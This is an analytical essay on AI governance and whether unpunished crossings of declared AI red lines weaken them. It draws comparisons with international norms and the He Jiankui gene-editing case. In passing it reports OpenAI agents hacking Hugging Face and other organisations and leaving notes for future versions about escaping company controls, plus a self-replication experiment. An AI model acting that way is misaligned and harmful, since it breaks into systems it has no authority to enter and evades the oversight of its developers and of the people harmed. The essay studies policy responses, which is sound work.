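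Kratsios's bluntness also makes it harder to accuse the administration of hypocrisy, though critics can still call its policy reckless. Refusal can hurt the United States if allies resent it or go ahead on their own. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, left some room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration still opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks, but was discussing with allies how to coordinate responses to certain national security threats.

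### The United Nations before and after the attack

The diplomatic calendar of 2026 allows a rough comparison of what governments did before and after the Hugging Face attack. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, shortly before the public learned of the break-in. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They discussed human rights, child protection, and above all the gap between countries that have computing power and skills and those that don't.

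Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcomed the wide attendance at the Dialogue but thought that participants had seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed. That makes it hard for critics to shame those responsible. The UN also had no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and the United States did not attend. Aneja and Gupta wanted the Dialogue to produce "enforceable red lines" and to give regulators and civil society practical tools for demanding accountability, such as incident reporting and rules on what governments may buy.

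When leaders gathered in New York in September, the Hugging Face attack was public knowledge and governments were discovering that OpenAI's agents had entered their own systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches to the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier. Most of that increase must have causes other than these incidents, since AI had become far more important in those four years. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

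France, which called the Council meeting, argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Beijing scientists had wanted to forbid AI from doing this two and a half years earlier. The timing suggests that the incidents did more than the scientists to put the issue on the Council's agenda, though France had hosted the 2025 summit and might have called a meeting anyway. The United States repeated its objection to global governance, while China's ambassador supported it.

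Yet the United States and China had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents at around the same time. An agreement between these two countries matters more than a declaration by a hundred others, because companies there build most of the leading models. Harm, or the fear of it, does more to bring about a deal on incidents than anyone's list of red lines. The deal also fits the position Helberg had set out in June, that the United States would talk to other governments about things that had gone wrong, or might, but would not let them decide what American companies could build.

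### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, and Xinhua reports that he wanted them to finish within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the measures he had in mind, which include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, but no prohibitions. Guterres said the matter was urgent because of recent cyberattacks and AI systems that behaved in ways their developers had not always anticipated.

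Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models, and thought this should be a condition of buying them. A small country could insist on this condition without waiting for a treaty, although a company might prefer to lose the sale.

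President Emmanuel Macron came closest to the market sanction the Beijing scientists had proposed. In a video message, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to agree to its principles to gain access to markets. Unlike the scientists, France and its European partners control access to a market. If they adopted Macron's proposal, companies would lose money by refusing to endorse the principles, whereas they usually have an incentive to endorse nothing.

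### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In early December, they had not agreed and had no realistic prospect of doing so. Guterres had just asked them to start discussing something less ambitious, on a timetable running to late 2027. The next session of the Global Dialogue is in New York in May.

Governments could still claim to have taken some of the smaller steps that the campaign's organisers suggested. One was a joint statement by willing ministers to launch treaty talks. Eighteen leaders have signed the Paris Call, but it sets out principles on AI security and does not open negotiations. The campaign may still count the Call as progress, since it has little to gain by announcing that it failed.

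Nobody seems to have blamed a particular government for the lack of an agreement, which is not surprising because the signatories set the deadline and no government accepted it. They also addressed their demand to governments in general, and accusing all of them does little damage to any. American opposition is the most obvious obstacle, but the Trump administration has never hidden it. Governments may also miss Guterres's own one-year target without any one of them being blamed. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else would have to complain.

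The campaign could give critics more evidence by publishing a list of which governments had backed negotiations, opposed them or said nothing. This would cost very little. Climate groups publish similar rankings every year.

### Google DeepMind's late safety report

Companies agreed to more at Seoul than ministers did, so they had more commitments they could break. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, but not all did so on time. In March 2025, a month after the summit, METR counted published policies from twelve of the 20 companies that had by then joined the commitments. Zhipu, whose chief executive had also signed the Beijing statement, was not among the twelve. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but missed that deadline too.

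The best-known complaint concerned Google, which had published a framework. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. It published the model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later, and later still it added that outsiders had tested the model. The Seoul companies had promised to be open about their risk assessments and the role of outsiders in them.

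On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI had organised their open letter. Google told TIME that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The company had also called the March release experimental and said it would publish the full documentation when it made the model generally available. The public could already use the model, so this was a rather narrow interpretation of deployment.

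The letter responded only to the declared standard, since nobody claimed that the model had hurt anyone. It shows how a powerless group can use somebody else's promise. PauseAI cannot regulate Google, but it could get legislators to repeat its complaint, which was easy to check because everyone knew the dates.

The response did not go much further than a letter, however. Google paid no fine and did not withdraw the model. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card at once. The criticism may have prompted this, but a legal duty is at least as good an explanation, because Google had meanwhile signed the EU's code of practice and the AI Act's duties for developers had taken effect in August.

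Google got more attention than companies that had published nothing, which is a little unfair. It had a well-known product and a British laboratory, and it had done enough for critics to show exactly what was missing. In experiments on the Paris Agreement, criticism similarly did the most damage to governments that had partly complied.

### Companies that rewrote their halt pledges

A company can also change its promise before it has to break it. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that no longer required it to pause alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and left open the possibility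 of a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI had made a milder change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for both changes is that a careful company that halts may only hand the lead to a careless one, which is reasonable but was equally so when the companies made their pledges.

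Suppose a company would lose 5 units of value by halting and 6, through lost trust, by breaking its pledge to halt. It would halt, but if it could rewrite the pledge beforehand and lose only 1, it would do that instead. The Seoul commitments leave this option open. Critics can still object to the revision, but they have to argue that the new policy is unwise, which is harder than showing that a company broke its word.

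Anthropic's critics objected, and the company's reputation for caution presumably suffered among people who follow such policies closely. The wider public was paying attention to its dispute with the Pentagon instead. Within a week, people showing their support for Anthropic in that dispute had pushed its Claude app to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. One week of downloads is weak evidence, but most customers had probably never heard of the halt pledge, whereas a quarrel about surveillance was easy to understand.

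### What the Hugging Face attack cost OpenAI

Officials responded to the Hugging Face attack much faster than to any missed deadline. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that by 4 August fifteen state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to preserve its records, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight".

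California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also stepping up an inquiry into several AI developers. By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 other organisations that its models had got past their security controls, disrupted their services or otherwise affected them.

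A declared red line doesn't seem to have produced any of this. Booth notes that Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that an AI company was responsible. Breaking into a computer was illegal well before the Beijing meeting. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models did not carry out cyberattacks, and he could have said so even if scientists had never declared a limit.

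One earlier promise may matter a good deal, though. Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising Politico's reporting). Bonta can take OpenAI to court if it breaks that agreement, which none of the governments that hosted the Seoul summit can do over the Seoul commitments.

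A declared line contributed to OpenAI's pause in training in August, which the company attributed to the cyber threshold in its own framework. The delay was probably expensive, and a company with no threshold might not have accepted it. But OpenAI announced the pause less than three weeks after admitting to the hack, when any company in its position would have wanted to look careful. The hack made it much riskier for OpenAI to ignore what the threshold required.

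OpenAI also joined other leading developers in a new non-binding agreement with the Trump administration that provides for stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Duball cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the text. The administration, which rejects limits set by other countries, was thus willing to accept limits that an AI company had drafted. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the developers would have to make the commitments more specific, much as they had to after Seoul.

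Outside scrutiny is still difficult. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees whom it accused of breaking its rules and sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were examining its response to the attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell auditors, and critics need that kind of information to show that a company has broken a promise.

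Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, has tried to impose a penalty itself by suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The complaint alleges that the agents stole credentials and uploaded malicious files, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group brings the case under California's unfair competition law, relying on the state's law against computer hacking. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

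The group's right to sue is uncertain because the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case. The group argues that it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. This argument has some support. In 2023 California's supreme court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer on a similar basis, provided that it had diverted the resources to something other than the lawsuit. OpenAI may find it hard to blame the agents, since another California law prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own.

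The group suing OpenAI wants the court to forbid the company and the agents it builds from entering computer systems without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is not seeking damages. The order would in effect be a red line. If the court granted it and an agent then broke into another company's servers, a judge could hold OpenAI in contempt.

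## Whether a crossing discredits the idea of red lines

If a court forbids OpenAI's agents to break into other people's computers, a judge can punish the next break-in. Few AI red lines have anyone like that behind them, and some people worry that each line a developer ignores makes the next one easier to ignore. Their argument runs like this:

1. A developer crosses a declared red line.
2. Nobody makes the developer pay for it.
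3. Observers conclude that AI red lines mean nothing.
4. Developers ignore the next line, and governments see no point in drawing one.

Some of the people making this argument want AI regulated. Early in 2026 they complained that advocates kept declaring lines nobody could enforce, which companies then crossed while arguing about definitions. They feared that if terrorists killed dozens of people with a chemical weapon that AI had helped them make, the public would see it as just another crossed line. Others replied that nobody concludes the law against murder is useless because people still commit murder. This comparison is a little too favorable to AI red lines, because police usually try to enforce the law against murder.

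### What observers expected in the first place

An unpunished crossing is informative only to someone who thought it might be punished. In the earlier example, a developer gained 3 by crossing a line but lost 10 if someone punished it, so it would respect the line only if it put the chance of punishment above 30 percent. Suppose several governments have endorsed the line, and the developer thinks it equally likely that they punish 70 percent of crossings and that they never punish anyone. Its estimate of the chance of punishment is therefore 35 percent, so it respects the line. Then a competitor crosses the line and is not punished. By Bayes' rule, the developer's estimate falls to 16 percent, and it crosses the line too.

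Now suppose that only scientists have declared the line, and the developer thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that anybody will enforce it at that rate. Its estimate of the chance of being punished falls from 3.5 percent to about 1 percent after the competitor's crossing, but it would have crossed the line even at 3.5 percent. Unpunished crossings therefore do the most damage to lines that governments have endorsed, because a line declared by people without power deters very little to begin with.

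For a crossing to discredit the idea of red lines, observers also have to notice that it had no consequences. Few can have learned much from the Fudan team's claim about self-replication, which hardly any officials mentioned. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced subpoenas and a lawsuit. These did not enforce an AI red line, but an executive at another company may not care about the difference after seeing that letting a model hack someone can be expensive.

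A red line can also work without deterring anyone if it becomes a norm, a shared expectation about what developers ought to do. After Syria crossed Obama's red line on chemical weapons without facing air strikes, it went on using them, and his threat lost credibility. Other governments still did not conclude that such weapons were acceptable, because the ban on them had a basis separate from his threat.

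### Disputes over a rule and over its application

Political scientists have tried to work out when breaches weaken a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In a dispute over application, people accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. Such disputes are normal, since nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, and they often make the rule more precise. People who dispute a norm's validity deny that anyone should have to follow it. If enough people come to think so, they stop describing breaches as breaches, and the norm decays.

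A government that mistreats prisoners and claims a valid exception to the ban on torture is disputing how the ban applies. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest that such a breach might even strengthen the ban, particularly if other governments condemn it. The ban on commercial whaling fared worse, because arguments about how to apply it turned into arguments about whether to have it. Japan had long hunted whales under an exception for scientific research, but in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial hunting.

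Talk alone can't sustain a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant breaches will destroy a norm over time, because people stop trusting that others feel bound by it.

In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues compared six cases, including torture, whaling and the slave trade. Norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only their application and the dispute did not become permanent. In the modern cases, challengers who went on to attack the norm itself did so because they thought the procedures of international institutions were unfair. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

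Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn are closer to the erosion argument. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann report that Panke and Petersohn think a norm begins to erode when states actively break it and nobody punishes them. On both accounts, a rule is in trouble if many actors break it and no one objects. The accounts differ over a breach that others condemn but don't punish. Scientists and NGOs can usually hope for no more than condemnation when a developer crosses one of their lines.

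### The Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice, which hears legal disputes between states, considered how breaches affect a rule in a case decided in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels and laying mines in Nicaraguan ports. The Court had to establish which rules of customary international law governed these acts. Customary law arises from what states do and what they believe the law requires, so frequent breaches might seem to destroy a customary rule.

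The International Court of Justice held that a rule could stand without perfect compliance, as long as states generally followed it and generally treated departures as breaches rather than signs of a new rule. If a state appeared to break a rule but defended itself by citing an exception within it, the effect was "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the excuse was a bad one.

The United States' legal defence was that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbours defend themselves, which the ban on using force allows. It had not claimed a new legal right to support rebels whose cause it liked. The Court thought such a claim might have begun to change the law if other states had accepted it.

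The Court ruled against the United States, which refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. The rule survived even though a powerful state had broken it without being punished. Russia still felt the need to claim self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the rule did not stop the invasion.

The judgment is less encouraging for AI red lines than it first appears, because the Court was discussing rules that states already recognised, and no state has recognised the Beijing lines. The Court also said that even recognition was not enough unless states' conduct confirmed it.

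### Excuses, refusals and silence

Companies accused of breaking their AI commitments have mostly disputed how those commitments apply. OpenAI did so over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google did so over its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both accepted that they had made a promise but denied breaking it. By the Court's reasoning, these excuses support the promises, because a company that thought its promise worthless would not need an excuse.

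Anthropic came closer to disputing the validity of the norm itself in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that its competitors would carry on. If the research on norms is right, this may have damaged the halt pledge more than OpenAI's narrow reading of its own framework did, even though Anthropic was more open about what it was doing. The American government goes much further and rejects global governance of AI altogether.

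Meta and Alibaba had no need to excuse the Fudan result, because no government accused them of a breach. If norms decay when people stop recognizing breaches as such, this silence is more worrying than a bad excuse. But the Beijing red line on copying was only nine months old and probably wasn't a norm yet. Indifference can stop a proposal from becoming a norm, which is a different problem from weakening an expectation that people already share.

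It also matters who decides that a breach has occurred. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch, 2023) traces how official findings about torture shaped the ban on it. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human rights bodies found that Greece and the United Kingdom had broken the ban, and developed a definition of torture in the process. Governments adopted that definition in the UN convention of 1984, although it left unclear how severe the treatment had to be. A UN committee later ruled against Israel and the United States over their interrogation of terrorism suspects. In 2008 it issued guidance confirming that the ban allows no exceptions.

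AI has no equivalent body. OpenAI itself decided which of its models had reached its Critical threshold, and nobody has the authority to rule that a developer has crossed a Beijing line. Without such rulings, a crossing is less likely to make the line clearer for the next developer.

But an enforcer that governments resent could make things worse. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) found in *Contestation from Within* that African objections to the duty to prosecute international crimes grew into broader challenges to international criminal justice, while American objections to the torture ban did not spread to other human rights norms. They attribute the difference mainly to hierarchy, which was much stronger in the institutions that dealt with prosecutions and caused frustration there.

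Trouble with one AI red line therefore need not discredit the others, but it might if governments thought the lines were imposed on them. The Beijing scientists' proposal to shut countries with weak rules out of global markets could create that impression, especially in countries that build no advanced AI and had no say in the rules.

### The line against edited babies

Geneticists drew a similar line at heritable genome editing in 2015. Such editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos that are then used to start a pregnancy, so the child's descendants may inherit the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which dates from 2012, had made this look feasible.

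In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The 12 organisers included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, and two scientists from China. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the questions about safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers acknowledged that only nations could regulate the practice, and they made no threats.

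In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong, where he was due to speak. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers called his claim "deeply disturbing" and said his procedure was irresponsible and did not conform with international norms. They criticised the weak medical reason for it, the study design, the treatment of the participants and the secrecy. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him in an open letter, and the Chinese government suspended his research.

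He Jiankui had an excuse of the kind the Court described in the Nicaragua case. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (2018) reports that he cited a 2017 report by the American academies as one reason he thought he could go ahead. The article questions his reading of the report, but also says that expert bodies had been too permissive.

A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) recounts. Implanting an edited embryo was not a specific crime in China at the time, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It also fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two of his colleagues. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has been a specific crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

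The scientists were less consistent. In the same statement that condemned He, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They listed several conditions, including independent oversight and a compelling medical need, but not the 2015 demand for broad agreement in society. The red line seems to have weakened, though He probably didn't cause that. The organisers pointed to three years of scientific progress, and the 2017 report had already set out conditions under which trials might be acceptable.

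An international commission added more detailed conditions in 2020, as Scientific American notes. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in March 2023, were firmer and called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

Scientists did not rush to follow He Jiankui's example. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry considered this premature, and Rebrikov has not announced any births.

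### How firm that line looks now

Businesses have since become interested. NPR (2025) reported in August 2025 that the company Manhattan Project was the first to announce plans for gene-edited babies. American rules prohibited this, but some observers thought the Trump administration might relax them. Cathy Tie, who ran the company, said she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". According to Undark (2026), the company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

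Tie is not exactly defying the 2015 line. The Washington organisers objected to clinical use "unless and until" two conditions were met, and they wanted the question revisited regularly. A company that tries to show that editing is safe is working on one of those conditions, though it can't secure the other, agreement in society, by itself.

The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan dispute the prohibition more directly. They argue that new molecular methods could make edits reversible, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). If the biology works, this would remove one of the 2015 organisers' reasons, which was that edits would be difficult to remove once they had entered the population. The argument does not depend on He having edited anyone.

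Others have defended the line. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. That year South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. A national dialogue followed in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by credible international oversight in the same month.

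Eight years after He Jiankui's announcement, nobody else has publicly claimed to have produced an edited baby. The line is under more pressure than it was in 2019, but because of better technology and new investors rather than his crossing, which if anything led to stronger laws.

### What is different about AI

He's case had several features that made it unusually easy to defend the line.

| Feature | He Jiankui's experiment | Frontier AI |
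|---|---|---|
| Who crossed the line | One scientist, who announced it himself | Large companies, or anyone who runs a model that a company has released for download |
| Whether the line covered the case | A pregnancy plainly counted as clinical use | Companies can dispute much of the wording |
| Money at stake | Little | Billions of dollars in revenue and investment |
| The state in charge | China was willing to prosecute | American officials have investigated hacking, but the government opposes international limits |
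| What colleagues or competitors stood to lose | Other scientists lost nothing by condemning him | A company that stops may lose its lead to one that doesn't |

It is sometimes easy to identify who crossed an AI red line. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within days of the first announcement, and investigators knew whom to subpoena. Downloadable models are a bigger problem. Meta and Alibaba could not have recalled the models in the Fudan experiment from everyone who had copied them, whereas a university can dismiss a scientist who crosses a line.

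Money probably matters more. The line against edited babies came under commercial pressure once start-ups hoped to build a business on crossing it legally, whereas AI companies had investors long before the scientists met in Beijing. These companies also compete to build the abilities that the scientists wanted to forbid.

A government loses little by jailing one embarrassing scientist, but neither the US nor China would lightly shut down one of its leading AI developers. The response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that officials will at least investigate a crossing that also appears to break an ordinary law. China likewise punished He under a general law on medical practice. An AI red line may therefore be easiest to defend where it overlaps with an existing crime such as hacking. The Beijing red line on self-copying lacks that overlap, because a model copying itself on its developer's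 own computers does not obviously break any law.

### Whether people have given up on AI red lines

There is little direct evidence that people dismiss new AI red lines because developers crossed the old ones. Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers eight or nine months after the Fudan team's first paper. The doubts they report concern how to define a line, when to draw it and how to verify compliance. Some researchers thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. None of the reported objections was that developers had already crossed earlier lines with impunity. The closest came from a researcher at a leading company, who expected that AI might reach a near-term threshold and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

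Opponents in government and industry have given other reasons too. Kratsios objected to bureaucracy and centralised control, and Anthropic cited its competitors. Sacks appealed to experience, but his complaint was that the pessimists' predictions had failed. These stated reasons are only weak evidence against erosion, because an official who has privately decided that red lines are useless may stop mentioning them. The clearest statements of the erosion argument are still the complaints from early 2026, and the people who made them mostly wanted lines that someone would enforce.

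Calls for red lines have continued. The Global Call came out nine months after the Fudan team's first paper and has since gained about 100 signatories. In July 2026, shortly before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) asked governments for enforceable lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. The group argues that such lines only apply existing human rights law. If so, an unpunished crossing breaches obligations states already have, and the line is harder to dismiss as a failed petition.

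The attack does not seem to have discouraged people from supporting red lines. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted the governments that host AI companies, and those involved in their supply chains, to set common limits with independent verification, according to Arete News. In October Lisa Thee, who leads work on red lines at the Global Council for Responsible AI, argued in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) that the cybersecurity industry's experience could help put such lines into practice.

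Many campaigners and officials still call for red lines, which we would not expect if crossings had discredited the whole idea. This doesn't prove that red lines work, because people may repeat a demand that nobody has met. No one has counted the calls before and after July 2026, either. The recent emphasis on verification and enforcement may be a response to lines that nobody could check, although the Beijing scientists were already asking for audits in 2024.

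Developers' behaviour is better evidence than campaigners' enthusiasm, and so far it is mixed. Anthropic weakened its halt pledge five months before the Hugging Face attack became public, and OpenAI paused some of its training a few weeks after it did. This is not what we would expect if companies were learning from crossings to ignore their own limits. But these are only two cases, and prosecutors were watching OpenAI. We would learn more from what a company does when its model reaches a published threshold and nothing has gone wrong in public.
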